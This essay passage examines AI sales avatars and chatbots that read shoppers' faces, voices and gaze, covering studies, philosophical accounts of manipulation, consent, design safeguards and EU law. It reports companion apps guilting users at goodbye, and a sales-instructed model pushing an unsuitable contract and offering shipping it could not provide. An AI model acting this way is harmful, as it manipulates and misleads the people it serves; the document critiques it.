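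Surveys appear to fill the gap. In one from July 2026, 57.5 per cent of American adults who used AI at least occasionally said they had bought something because of a chatbot's recommendation. But a person counts after a single purchase, however many conversations came to nothing. If each conversation leads to a purchase with probability q, and they are independent, the chance of at least one purchase in m conversations is

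1 − (1 − q)^m.

With q = 0.05 and m = 17, this is about 58 per cent. A chatbot that prompts a purchase in one conversation out of 20 could therefore produce the survey's result among people who have asked it for shopping advice 17 times. Almost as many people in the survey said that a chatbot had talked them out of a purchase, and the two shares differed by no more than a tenth of a percentage point.

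AI assistants don't usually push for a sale unless someone tells them to. Tannenbaum (2026), in *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)*, searched the first replies to 56 explicit requests for buying advice. Of the replies, 24 contained a recommendation, but none contained phrases such as "add to cart" or "book a demo".

Tannenbaum then gave a small model, GPT-5-nano, five invented shopping cases, once with instructions to be a helpful assistant and once with instructions to sell. As a seller, it proposed a concrete next step in all five cases, compared with two as an assistant. In each role, it clearly picked the right product in only three cases. As a seller, it recommended a 24-month contract to a customer who needed an office but might outgrow it within six months. It also offered to ship a cable, though it had no way to ship anything. Five cases are too few to measure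 how often such errors happen, but a shop that counts only attempts to close a sale would score the office recommendation as a success.

### What companion apps do when someone says goodbye

Some companies already use emotional pressure on customers who try to end a conversation. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined 1,200 real farewells in the most-downloaded companion apps, where people chat with an AI friend or partner. The AI responded to 37 per cent of them with one of six tactics. These included making the user feel guilty, hinting at something they were about to miss, and writing as if physically holding them back.

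The researchers then tried these tactics in experiments with 3,300 American adults. After saying goodbye, people who faced the tactics chatted up to 14 times as much as those who got a neutral farewell. The multiple is probably so large because people normally write very little after a goodbye. Some people stayed out of curiosity, and others because they were angry and wanted to answer back. Enjoyment did not explain the extra chatting.

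In a final experiment, the tactics also made people feel more manipulated, more inclined to stop using the app and more likely to speak badly of it. Needy or coercive wording caused the worst reactions. A company that measured only the length of conversations would see that the tactics prolonged them but miss these harms.

A companion app earns money when people stay or subscribe, so its AI resembles a sales avatar more than the word "friend" suggests. It uses a typed goodbye as its cue to act. In a virtual furniture shop, a sales avatar could respond in the same way when a customer turns her head towards the door. The headset already tracks head movement to draw the room, so no extra sensors would be needed, although no shop is known to use the data this way.

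### Cameras and microphones that read customers

Companies have also measured customers' faces and voices, mostly to report on them or to advise staff. In 2018, ViaQuatro, which runs a line of the São Paulo metro, installed cameras in advertising screens on its platform doors. Software estimated the age and gender of passengers who looked at the screens and classified their expressions as happy, dissatisfied, surprised or neutral. The Brazilian consumer group Idec sued. A court had the cameras switched off within months and later ruled against the company on consent and data protection grounds. The system counted reactions to adverts but did not converse with passengers, and no published figures show that it led to any sales.

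Shopping centres have focused more on visitors' demographics than on their emotions. In 2020, Canada's privacy commissioner found that the property company Cadillac Fairview had put cameras inside the digital maps at 12 malls, where most visitors would not have expected them. The cameras had captured about five million images of visitors' faces, and software had estimated age and gender from them.

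Research on emotion-reading in shops doesn't prove that shops use it. *Retail managers' preparedness to capture customers' emotions*, for example, reports the development of a system that detects customers' feelings in still pictures, and explores managers' attitudes to such tools. Managers who say in an interview that they like the idea may never buy the software.

Deployment of voice analysis has gone further because call centres already record their calls. The American company Cogito sold software that measured how fast people spoke, how often they interrupted and how tense they sounded, and prompted the employee during the call, for example to slow down or show more empathy. The insurer MetLife was a customer. In Hungary, the data protection authority found in 2022 that Budapest Bank had used software to estimate customers' emotions from recorded calls and decide which dissatisfied customers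 to ring back.

Patents describe systems much closer to the sofa avatar. In 2013 Google obtained one for glasses that detect which adverts the wearer looks at and estimate the wearer's emotional response from their pupils. Advertisers would pay for each look. Walmart applied for a patent on a shopping trolley whose handle measures heart rate, temperature and grip, so that staff can check on a customer who seems stressed. A patent lets a company stop others from using an idea but doesn't oblige it to build anything. Google banned adverts from apps for its Glass headset in the same year it obtained the gaze patent.

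### What device makers say about the data

Apple says that what a Vision Pro wearer looks at stays private. An app learns what she selects by tapping her fingers together, but not what she looked at beforehand, so the shop would never learn about the three glances at the sofa's price label. Apple's App Store rules also forbid apps to use health data or data from face-mapping tools for advertising or marketing. An immersive app can still track the wearer's head and, with her permission, listen to her voice.

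Meta's rules for the Quest Pro, its 2022 headset with eye cameras, were looser. The headset processed images of the eyes on the device and then deleted them, but it could pass the direction of gaze to an app if the wearer agreed. The app developer's own privacy policy then governed how the developer used that data. That year Nick Clegg, then a senior Meta executive, told the *Financial Times* that the company might use such data to learn whether people engaged with an advert, without selling the data to advertisers.

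In October 2025 Meta announced that from 16 December it would use what people say to its AI, by text or voice, to choose the posts and adverts they see. Somebody who chats about hiking might see adverts for boots. Meta excluded topics such as health, religion and politics, and did not introduce the change in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea at first. The announcement also matters for smart glasses, because Meta's AI is built into its Ray-Bans. Klosowski (2026) observes in *Think Twice Before Buying or Using Meta's Ray-Bans* that smart glasses have gone from a niche product to the mainstream.

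OpenAI took a different approach when it announced adverts in ChatGPT in January 2026. It said it would match adverts to the topic of a conversation, keep them separate from the answers and not show the conversation to advertisers. Under those terms, an advertiser can show an advert to someone who is discussing sofas but can't have ChatGPT itself persuade them to buy one.

These promises apply to particular products at particular times, and a company can change them. They also cover adverts more than a seller's own avatar. A furniture shop that adjusts its sales pitch to a customer's voice doesn't have to buy an advert or pass her data to anyone.

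### Whether any product closes the loop

No AI seller is known to change its pitch in response to a customer's bodily signals, the way the sofa avatar does. Some products have come close in different ways.

In 2015, the advertising agency M&C Saatchi put up a poster in London for an invented brand of coffee. A camera registered whether passers-by looked happy, sad or neutral, and software kept the pictures and slogans that held people's attention and dropped the others. The advert changed in response to people's faces, but it was adapted to the crowd rather than to individuals, and there was no real product to buy. Cogito's software worked on one customer at a time, during the call, but a human employee did the talking and could ignore the software's prompts. Many of the calls were about service rather than sales.

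Voice agents may be able to adapt a sales pitch to a customer's emotions without a separate emotion detector. Older systems turned speech into text first, so sighs and hesitations were lost before the language model could respond to them. GPT-Realtime, the OpenAI model behind Yamada Denki's agent, processes the audio directly. If a customer hears a price and says "Hm, nice" in a flat voice, the model can in principle respond to the tone by suggesting a cheaper refrigerator. Neither company has published evidence that it does this, or that it sells more as a result. A shop could test both by giving the model audio from half its customers and only transcripts from the rest.

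## When such selling is manipulation, and whether shoppers can consent

No shop is known to use an avatar that reads its customers' bodily signals, so anyone judging such selling has to use invented cases. Here are three involving a customer shopping for a sofa. In the first, she looks back and forth between the monthly instalment and the total price, the software reports confusion, and the avatar explains again how the instalments add up. In the second, she goes quiet, the software reports hesitation, and the avatar mentions that the offer ends on Sunday. In the third, the avatar copies her nods a few seconds after she makes them while it lists the sofa's features.

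This example assumes that the software reads the shopper correctly and that both avatars tell the truth. If the same offer will be back on Monday, the second avatar is lying, and people can object to that without a theory of manipulation.

Philosophers usually contrast manipulation with rational persuasion, which gives people reasons, and with coercion, which leaves them no acceptable alternative. They disagree about what makes an influence manipulative.

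### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions, by targeting and exploiting weak points in how they decide. An influence is covert in this sense if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it.

All three avatars hide from the customer that a reading of her face or head prompted what they did. Alan Strudler, one of the philosophers covered in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), asks more narrowly whether the influence works only because the person is unaware of how it works. The second explanation of the instalments would help her just as much if she knew what had prompted it. The copied nods probably would not work as well if she knew about them, since people who notice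 the copying may find it creepy. The deadline falls somewhere in between, because she can weigh it but might discount it if the avatar added, "I'm telling you now because you seem to be wavering."

Michael Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, argues that manipulation doesn't have to be hidden. In one of his examples, a woman who works in online marketing and is about to turn thirty sees more and more adverts for baby products. She knows exactly why she is getting them and tries to ignore them. She had no plans for children, but she begins to have doubts. Klenk thinks the adverts manipulate her even though she sees through them. Someone who holds that manipulation must be hidden can reply that a person who recognises the pressure and gives in has still made her own decision, if perhaps for a bad reason.

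Klenk's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that if manipulation has to stay hidden, a customer who notices the copied nods has not been manipulated, even though the avatar treated her like everyone else. Whether the shop manipulates people would then depend on how alert they are, and the easy remedy would be to educate customers and leave the shop alone. One fix is to count failed attempts at hidden influence as manipulation too. Klenk notes that Susser and colleagues reject this, but it seems a sensible way to judge a shop that copies thousands of people's nods without knowing who will notice.

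### Bypassing or subverting reason

A second group of accounts focuses on how the influence affects a person's reasoning. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, calls this the dominant view and argues against it. As Gorin describes it, a manipulator bypasses or subverts someone's ability to revise her beliefs logically, weigh her options against her own values and act on her conclusions.

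Bypassing would mean changing what she does without engaging that ability, as people imagine subliminal advertising does. The copied nods come closest, but she is still thinking about the price and the dog. Subverting is a looser idea. Gorin's examples include officials who frighten the public before introducing a law that will increase their own power. Another is a doctor who wants a patient to turn down a treatment, and so tells her that 10 per cent of patients die rather than that 90 per cent survive.

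The avatar with the deadline resembles the officials if worry makes the shopper give the deadline more weight than it deserves. Saving 200 euros is a good reason to decide by Sunday, but not to buy without measuring the front door.

In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, Sunstein (2015) argues that an influence is manipulative to the extent that it doesn't "sufficiently engage or appeal to" a person's capacity for reflection. By this definition, mentioning the deadline once would be mildly manipulative, and bringing it up every time she hesitates would be worse. Sunstein adds that people who have been manipulated often feel justifiably betrayed afterwards. A shop could check for that by telling some customers what the avatar had done and asking whether they still wanted the sofa, much as Salvi and colleagues did with their books. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) uses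 a similar definition to test AI models, treating manipulation as deliberately circumventing or weakening people's capacity to reason.

Gorin's main counterexample is a man who will inherit money if his cousin dies. The cousin believes that life would be pointless without God, so the man uses the best arguments he can find to talk him out of his faith, expecting him to kill himself. Gorin regards this as manipulation, even though the arguments engage the cousin's reason throughout. A much milder version could happen in the furniture shop. Suppose the avatar explains the instalments clearly and correctly because the shop earns more from the credit than from the sofa. The most innocent of the three cases now looks doubtful, even though the explanation is the same.

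### Exploiting a weakness

In a 1978 paper discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joel Rudinow argued that people manipulate others either by deceiving them or by playing on a supposed weakness. In his view, pressure counts as manipulation only if the manipulator aims it at a supposed weakness that would make the person unable to resist.

Sensors matter more under this account than under the others because they let an avatar target individual shoppers. The avatar can wait to mention a deadline until its software detects that someone is wavering, whereas a sign announcing that the offer ends on Sunday puts the same pressure on everyone who reads it. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) uses a similar idea to classify manipulative AI conversations. Its criteria are whether the AI conceals an aim, such as selling a more expensive product, whether it exploits a vulnerability, and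 whether it tailors the influence to the individual. A conversation can count as manipulative without meeting all three.

The customer's hesitation may or may not be a weakness. She may be tired and want the conversation to end, in which case the deadline exploits her tiredness. But she may instead be working out whether she can afford 1,900 euros, and then the avatar is interrupting sound reasoning. Her pupils and heart rate would look much the same in both cases, so the shop would not know which it was doing and would presumably mention the deadline anyway.

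Confusion is also a weakness, but an explanation removes it. An avatar that noticed the confusion and hurried the shopper to sign would be exploiting it. The nods appeal to people's liking for those who move as they do. "Weakness" seems a harsh word for that liking, since it helps people get along, but it has nothing to do with the quality of the sofa.

### Indifference to the customer's reasons

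Klenk's own account focuses on the seller's attitude. Someone acts manipulatively if he wants a person to do, think or feel something and chooses a way to bring it about without regard to whether it shows her any reasons she has to do so. He first called this carelessness but, as he explains in *Rethinking Manipulation*, dropped the word because it suggested that manipulators are lazy. A manipulator can plan every detail and still not care whether his victim sees good reasons.

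The account can be applied by asking whether the seller would have chosen the same method even if that method had not shown the customer her reasons. The seller plainly would have chosen the copied nods anyway. The deadline does give her a reason, but a shop that times it to her hesitation has probably chosen it for its effect.

Suppose a shop tests two avatars, one that explains again when customers look confused and one that carries on, and keeps the first because it sells more. Under Klenk's account, even this helpful avatar is manipulative, because the shop would have kept the other one if confused customers had bought more. The avatar would not be manipulative if the shop made it explain until customers could state the total price themselves, and kept doing so even when this reduced sales.

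Klenk also doubted that AI systems could aim to reveal reasons, since most of them couldn't grasp what a reason was. That doubt is much less convincing now that language models can discuss a buyer's reasons at length. The test is still useful when applied to the people who decide what the avatar is trained to achieve.

| Account | Explains again | Mentions the deadline | Copies nods |
|---|---|---|---|
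| Hidden influence | Hardly, as it would work in the open | Partly, as only the timing is hidden | Yes |
| Bypassing or subverting reason | No, though Gorin's cousin makes this doubtful | Yes, if worry distorts her judgement | Yes, on a loose reading |
| Exploiting a weakness | No, it removes one | Yes, if she is tired rather than thinking | Arguable |
| Indifference to reasons | Yes, if the shop cares only about sales | Usually | Yes |

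The accounts also imply different remedies. A shop that wanted to avoid hidden influence could put up a notice about the nods, while one that accepted Klenk's account would have to change what it rewards the avatar for.

Calling something manipulation doesn't settle whether it is wrong. Klenk accepts that much ordinary selling counts as manipulation under his account, and that some of it may be harmless. Shlomo Cohen, another philosopher in the encyclopedia, argues that manipulation is not even typically bad, because people constantly use it to put one another at ease. A more common view is that manipulation is presumed wrong, but that this presumption can give way in some settings, such as games, or to stronger reasons. Selling a sofa is not an emergency, so the shop could justify the deadline and the nods only if they benefited the customer or she agreed to them.

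### What human salespeople do

A good furniture salesman goes over the instalments again when a customer looks puzzled, mentions the deadline when a couple start to drift towards the door, and nods along without thinking about it. Nobody expects him to get written permission to read a customer's face. Many customers would be worse off with a salesman who couldn't read faces, especially those too embarrassed to say they haven't understood. On this view, an avatar with sensors only restores the attention shoppers lost when they stopped going to shops.

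This is a good defence of the first avatar. It is weaker for the other two, since people also complain about pushy salesmen, but critics still have to say what is new. Rosenberg answers that AI sellers will be more effective, partly because they can detect signals that people miss. The evidence for that is thin so far, since bodily signals are a poor guide to what someone feels. Critics have a better argument in the number of shoppers AI sellers can reach and how much they can remember about each one.

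A salesman who serves 20 customers a day, 250 days a year, meets 5,000 people a year. In the earlier example, a shop needed about 74,000 customers to reliably detect a rise in sales from 9 to 9.6 per cent. The salesman would need nearly 15 years to serve that many, so in practice he would never find out whether the trick worked. A large online retailer might find out in a week and, if it worked, use it on every customer. A seller with enough customers can therefore discover and exploit effects too small for any person to notice.

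However, the public benefits from the fact that outsiders can inspect an avatar's written instructions more readily than a salesman's charm. This is a practical reason to agree with Tarsney's argument in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* that AI-generated content should meet stricter standards on manipulation than people ordinarily do.

A salesman may remember a few regular customers, but he forgets most people and eventually changes jobs. A platform can store which arguments worked on each customer indefinitely. Rosenberg proposes banning such records and limiting or banning the feedback loops. The ban on records seems easier to draft. A loop that clears up confusion uses the same sensors and steps as one that exploits hesitation, so a ban on loops would have to depend on the seller's aim.

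The argument from involuntary signals is less clear-cut. A customer can't control her pupils, but she can't control a blush either, and a salesman can see it. She can usually see the salesman looking, though, and can turn away if she doesn't want him to watch her do sums. A headset moves with her, so turning away doesn't stop it from tracking her pupils.

A shopper can also read a human salesman, who may glance at his manager when she asks whether a frame is solid wood. He can fake sympathy, but he has to keep it up in person all day, whereas an avatar shows whatever expression its makers choose. Knowing this may not protect her. *Emotional Plausibility vs. Emotional Truth* (Bhat and Long, 2025) describes research in which people felt understood by an AI even though they knew it had no real understanding. Bhat and Long also examined six popular chatbots, with ten prompted conversations on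 each, and found that warm and affirming language was normal across them, though none was a sales avatar.

### Whether a shopper can agree to it

Many of these objections are weaker if the customer consents to the sensing. Her consent should be informed, specific, free and revocable, and the law has its own version of these conditions. It should also not result from manipulation, which many ethicists think makes consent invalid. So the avatar should not be the one asking for consent. If a chatbot can persuade readers to choose sponsored books, an avatar can probably persuade shoppers to tick a consent box.

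*Being informed* is difficult even with a plain screen. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to join a fictitious social network. About three-quarters skipped the privacy policy, and 98 per cent missed clauses in the terms of service that let the network share their data with their employers and take their first-born child as payment.

Reading the terms would not be enough for the sofa customer either. She might understand "we measure where you look" without realising that gaze can reveal her sexual preferences. The shop itself may not know what it is inferring. If a program has learned only that customers who lean back respond to offers to pay in instalments, nobody has found out what leaning back reveals about them, so nobody can explain it to her.

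Researchers face the same problem when a study requires hiding the sensing from participants. An ethics committee approved the hidden sensing in *Sensed but Not Told* on the understanding that the deception would end halfway through and that everyone would get an explanation. The topics were everyday opinions, not financial decisions, and people could stop at any time. A shop that hid its sensing from someone making a 1,900-euro purchase would be going beyond what the committee allowed, and it would not have to explain itself afterwards unless the law required it.

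Consent is hard to make *specific* because a headset needs some of the same measurements as a sales avatar to work. A customer who allows "eye tracking" so that the menus work has not agreed to let a shop use her glances to time its deadline. A headset could display a separate question for each purpose, but then she would have more questions to answer, and the students in the experiment didn't read the ones they had.

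*Free* consent means that a shopper can refuse without losing much. She can decline the eye cameras if the shop also works without them, but VR requires head tracking, so she can refuse that only by leaving. A discount for allowing sensing seems fair if the shop hasn't raised the normal price to pay for it. It becomes less fair when every shop in the headset offers the same terms.

Consent may be only partly *revocable*. Software can switch off a sensor instantly, but what the shop has already learned may remain in the shopper's profile or in a program trained on reactions from her and thousands of other people. She also has to realise that she wants to withdraw, which is less likely if the deadline has made her focus on completing the purchase.

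Other people near the headset never get the chance to agree. Its outward cameras and microphones may record the customer's two children as they run through the living room. A parent can consent for her own children, but not for their friends or a visiting neighbour. For *In Situ with Bystanders of Augmented Reality Glasses*, Denning, Dehlawi and Kohno (2014) took mock AR glasses into cafés and interviewed 31 people sitting nearby. Most were indifferent or unhappy about the device, and people were interested in being asked before it recorded them.

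Some customers may be children. In 2023, Meta lowered the minimum age for its Quest headsets from 13 to 10 for parent-managed accounts. Bhat and Long cite decades of research in which children attributed feelings and intentions to a machine even when they could say it was "just a machine". A ten-year-old who thinks the avatar will be sad if she leaves is under pressure that her parent may not have foreseen when setting up the account.

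### What people say and what they do

Surveys suggest that many people dislike emotion inference, but that their answers depend on who gets the data and why. Andrew McStay's *Empathic media and advertising* (2016) reports a survey of 2,068 British adults about emotion detection, including in outdoor advertising. About half were "not OK" with it in any form. Just under a third were OK with it if the data could not identify them, and about 8 per cent were OK with it even if the data could.

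*Privacy-Aware Eye Tracking Using Differential Privacy* (Steil, Hagestedt and colleagues, 2019) reports a survey of 124 people about eye tracking. Respondents generally agreed to share gaze data with a government health agency or for research, which is weak evidence that they would share it with a furniture shop. The sample was also small, and people who answer an online survey about eye tracking may be unusually interested in it.

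Neither survey described an avatar that changes its pitch during the conversation, and both predate the chatbots many people now use every day. Opinions could have shifted either way since then. The British answers show why wording matters. A company could report that nearly four in ten people accept emotion detection if it counted everyone who accepted it on some terms, or that fewer than one in ten accept it when it identifies them. The second figure is the relevant one for a headset that recognises its wearer by her movements.

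The most relevant experiment on how shoppers behave in practice is 25 years old. In *E-privacy in 2nd Generation E-Commerce*, Spiekermann, Grossklags and Berendt (2001) asked 171 people how much they cared about privacy and then sent them shopping with a three-dimensional, human-like sales bot. Most had said that privacy was important to them, but they answered a majority of the bot's questions, including highly personal ones. Different privacy statements did not change how much they revealed.

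One interpretation of the experiment is that people care less about privacy than they say, and that shops should judge their preferences by what they do. Customers may have thought good advice was worth answering the bot's questions. The other interpretation is that conversation leads people to reveal things they would have preferred to keep private. The experiment can't show which is right, but the bot's customers knew what they were telling it and could have left any question blank. A customer whose pupils reveal her reactions doesn't choose what to disclose, so her continued use of a headset is poor evidence that she accepts what a shop does with that information. A shop could get better evidence by offering the same avatar with and without sensing, at the same price, and counting how many people chose each after trying both.

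### Safeguards in the design

*Sensed but Not Told* proposes three safeguards: a lasting indicator, a real mode without sensing, and an audit trail. Processing data on the headset is a fourth.

The indicator would show when an AI has access to bodily data and when it uses them to shape a reply. Wei and colleagues want it to show where the data go rather than a guess such as "you seem tense", which could be wrong. This would help with the deadline, because a light that came on just as the avatar said "Sunday" would show her that it was using her data at that moment. If the avatar used the data in every sentence, the light would always be on and she would soon ignore it. Explanations can also backfire, as in research cited by Bhat and Long where people trusted an AI more when its decisions were explained, even if the explanation was nonsense.

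The mode without sensing does more for consent because it lets customers refuse. Wei and colleagues insist that switching sensing off should remove both the data and the instructions to act on them, and that people should still be able to use the service. The switch should also be available throughout the conversation, not only on the first screen. The default matters too, because if sensing starts on, the number of customers who turn it off will mostly reflect how many looked for the switch, not how many object to sensing.

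An audit trail would record which signals the AI received, when it received them, and which instructions were active. It does little for the customer during the conversation, but it is the only one of the four that bears directly on Klenk's question about the seller's aims. If the log showed that the avatar explained the instalments to confused customers only when the explanation led to a sale, an auditor would have evidence about those aims. The auditor would also need to know what the company trained the avatar to maximise, which a log of conversations doesn't contain. A detailed log would also be a record of what works on each customer, the kind of record that Rosenberg wants to ban. Keeping it for a short time, under a code instead of a name, would reduce the danger but not remove it.

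Processing on the device means that pictures of her eyes never leave the headset. This protects her if someone breaks into the shop's computers, and it makes it harder for two shops to find out that they share a customer. On-device processing doesn't stop the avatar from using her reactions. The headset could analyse the pictures, delete them, and send the shop the words "hesitating now". The shop could then truthfully advertise that it never sees her eyes, and the avatar could still mention Sunday when she hesitates. Apple's arrangement protects her better because the Vision Pro also keeps the result from the shop's app.

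## What the law forbids, permits and leaves open

Suppose the customer in the headset hears the price of the sofa, 1,900 euros, and goes quiet. Software infers hesitation from her pupils and voice. The avatar then offers her the sofa for 1,700 euros if she orders within a minute, and she does.

Whether the shop has broken the law depends on where she lives, what the software did with the readings and whether the offer really ended after a minute. No court is known to have ruled on an avatar like this one, so a lawyer would have to apply more general rules.

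### The European ban on manipulation

The European Union's AI Act bans a short list of AI practices. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, and breaking one can cost a company 35 million euros or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Article 5(1)(a) bans manipulation only when four conditions are all met. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) gives the Commission's interpretation of each condition, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what they mean.

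Someone must first sell, supply or use an AI system. The shop uses one, so this condition is easily met.

The system must also use a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. In one of the European Commission's examples of manipulation, which is very close to the sofa case, an emotion recognition system secretly infers what consumers feel so that a company can offer them higher prices when they are most likely to buy. The sofa avatar lowered the price, so the shop could argue that it did the customer a favour, but the secrecy and the timing are the same. By contrast, the Commission regards a system that openly analyses customers' emotions to support them as lawful persuasion. An avatar that told the customer it was watching for confusion, and then explained the instalments again, would probably be lawful.

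The shop isn't exempt just because nobody planned the countdown. The ban also covers systems that learn manipulative techniques in training, unless the behaviour is incidental and the provider has taken suitable precautions.

The third condition is that the technique materially distorts behaviour, which means that it appreciably impairs the customer's ability to make an informed decision and so leads her to a decision she would not otherwise have made. A minute is too short to measure the front door or look up another shop's price, but she had seen the sofa, knew what it cost and could have said no. An authority would normally consider how the average person in the targeted group would react, but the Commission accepts that the authority may have to look at a single person when the manipulation is highly personalised.

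If the shop had tried the countdown on a random half of its hesitant customers, its records would show how many extra people bought because of it, but not whether their judgement was impaired or they just liked saving 200 euros. A high return rate would suggest impaired judgement.

The case probably fails on the fourth condition, significant harm. Financial loss counts as harm, and the Commission considers how severe the harm is, how long it lasts, whether it can be undone and how vulnerable the person is. This customer received a sofa, and she may well like it. If she bought it at a distance, EU law also generally gives her 14 days to withdraw, unless it was made to her specifications.

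The Commission says that the number of people affected matters, but that the effect on each individual must also be significant. Many small harms therefore don't add up to a significant one. This makes the ban poorly suited to AI sellers, which can profit from tiny effects on many people. In the earlier example, a weak signal produced 600 extra sales per 100,000 customers.

Article 5(1)(b) separately bans AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban requires significant harm, but not proof that the person's ability to make an informed decision was impaired. Hesitation and tiredness are not on the list. The Commission also leaves out loneliness, because anyone can be lonely, though exploiting it may still fall under the ban on manipulation. Over-indebtedness can count as a vulnerability, so if the avatar had learned that the customer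 was deep in debt and pushed her into expensive credit, the shop would face much greater legal risk than it does over a discount on a sofa.

### Reading emotions at work and in shops

The AI Act also bans software that infers emotions, but only in workplaces and educational institutions, and with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. The furniture shop would break this ban if it used software to track a salesman's mood from his voice, but not if it used the same software on his customer.

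The Act protects customers mainly through notices. Article 50(3) requires anyone who uses an emotion recognition system to inform the people exposed to it. The law firm William Fry points out that this is in addition to the notices required by data protection law. Another firm, Covington, adds that the information must be clear and given no later than the first interaction or exposure. The avatar's provider must also make sure that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious.

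These duties have applied since 2 August 2026. According to the law firm COBALT, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July postponed other parts of the Act but not the shop's duty to give notice.

Article 50 requires transparency but doesn't restrict what AI can be used for, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. A shop that displays "This avatar uses emotion recognition" before the conversation could still use the customer's pupils to decide when to start its countdown. In the Adelaide experiment, a similar announcement made people rate the chatbot as less persuasive but had no detectable effect on how much their opinions changed.

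A seller might try to avoid even the duty to notify customers. The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, which under the Act need not identify anyone. Hesitation over a purchase seems close enough to an intention to count. But a program could learn which offer tends to work after which change in pupil size without labelling the customer as hesitating. It is unsettled whether such a program infers an intention, though it would be odd if the duty depended on an internal label that customers never see.

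The Act also classes emotion recognition as high-risk, which will bring duties to manage risks, keep automatic logs and provide human oversight. The 2026 amendments postponed these duties for biometric systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The logs would be the closest equivalent in current law to the audit trail that Wei and colleagues propose. Until the duties apply, an investigator can't count on the shop to have recorded what data the avatar received before it made its offer.

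### When a pupil counts as sensitive data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any information about an identifiable person, so it covers a record of the customer's pupils that is linked to her account. It gives extra protection to "special categories" of data, which a company may generally process only with explicit consent or under a few narrow exceptions.

Her pupil measurements could fall into a special category if the shop used them to identify her, or if they revealed something about her health, sex life or sexual orientation. In 2022 the Court of Justice ruled that data can belong to a special category even if they reveal sexual orientation only indirectly, for example through a partner's name in an official's published declaration of interests. Since gaze can reveal sexual preferences, a broad reading of that ruling could cover a great deal of eye tracking. A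 short record of glances at a sofa and its price label reveals much less, so a court might well treat it as ordinary personal data.

Ordinary data still need a legal basis. The shop might claim a "legitimate interest" in selling sofas, but it would have to weigh that interest against the customer's interests. Budapest Bank relied on this basis when it analysed the emotions in its customers' calls. The Hungarian authority found that the bank had neither weighed the interests properly nor told customers about the analysis, and fined it 250 million forints. A furniture shop that hid its sensing from customers would face the same objections.

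Consent is the safer legal basis. Under the GDPR, it must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and as easy to withdraw as to give. Even if the customer has not consented, she can object to profiling for direct marketing at any time and the shop must then stop, but she can only do this if she knows about the profiling.

Some of these protections may weaken. In October 2026, EU member states agreed a position that would explicitly recognise legitimate interest as a basis for training AI, according to *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage* (Soares, 2026). They also dropped the Commission's proposed unconditional right to object to such training. The change would make it easier for a shop to train its next avatar on recordings of this customer, but would not settle whether the avatar may use her reactions to sell to her during the conversation.

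For smart glasses, regulators are more worried about bystanders. The European Data Protection Board said in October that makers and service providers cannot shift their legal duties onto the wearer, though its statement is not binding. Soares also cites a German study in which 61 per cent of adults did not recognise that the light on Meta's glasses meant the glasses were recording, so an indicator light may not protect shoppers well. Dutch groups have asked an Amsterdam court to halt sales of the glasses, and expect a ruling by 24 December.

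### Whether the minute was real

Consumer law covers the countdown more directly than the AI Act or the GDPR. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 always prohibits falsely stating that an offer is available only for a very limited time in order to get an immediate decision. If the customer could have come back the next day and paid 1,700 euros, the shop has broken the law, and nobody needs to prove that she was harmed.

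If the offer really ended after a minute, an authority would have to show that the shop acted aggressively or fell short of professional standards, and that this was likely to affect an average consumer's decision. The directive does not require the harm to be significant. According to the European Commission, even accurate information can be misleading if a seller presents it in a way that distorts people's decisions. The Court of Justice also accepted in 2024 that an average consumer may have cognitive biases. The shop could still win, since short offers are common in ordinary retail. But the law lets an authority object to the timing of a true statement, and timing is this avatar's most distinctive feature.

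Sellers in the EU must also tell customers before a distance purchase if automated decision-making has personalised the price. The avatar offered 1,700 euros because of this customer's reactions, so the shop would break the law if it didn't tell her that the price was personalised. A single line of text would be enough, and it wouldn't have to mention the data about her pupils.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

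On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed replacing the 2005 directive with a regulation that would apply directly in every member state. The Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) says the mandate for the proposal includes online profiling, especially where companies exploit consumers' vulnerabilities.

Article 10 would forbid any trader to design or run an online interface in a way that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the similar ban now in the Digital Services Act applies only to online platforms. Article 10 would also cover other traders, such as a furniture shop with its own app. An avatar's conversation is probably part of the interface, although the rule seems to have been written with buttons and menus in mind.

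The proposal would also ban ten specific tricks. One is falsely claiming that a product is almost sold out, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026). Another is repeatedly trying to make people reverse their decisions, which could cover an avatar that answers every "no" with another offer, but probably not one that makes a single offer when someone hesitates.

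The rules on personalisation are narrower. Article 13 would ban prices based on profiling only where they are likely to cause harm and the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the customer is a minor or vulnerable. Article 12 would ban advertising based on profiling if it targets minors or uses special categories of data. The Commission's impact assessment preferred an option with a wider ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that Article 12 leaves it out. That ban would have been the most relevant to the sofa case.

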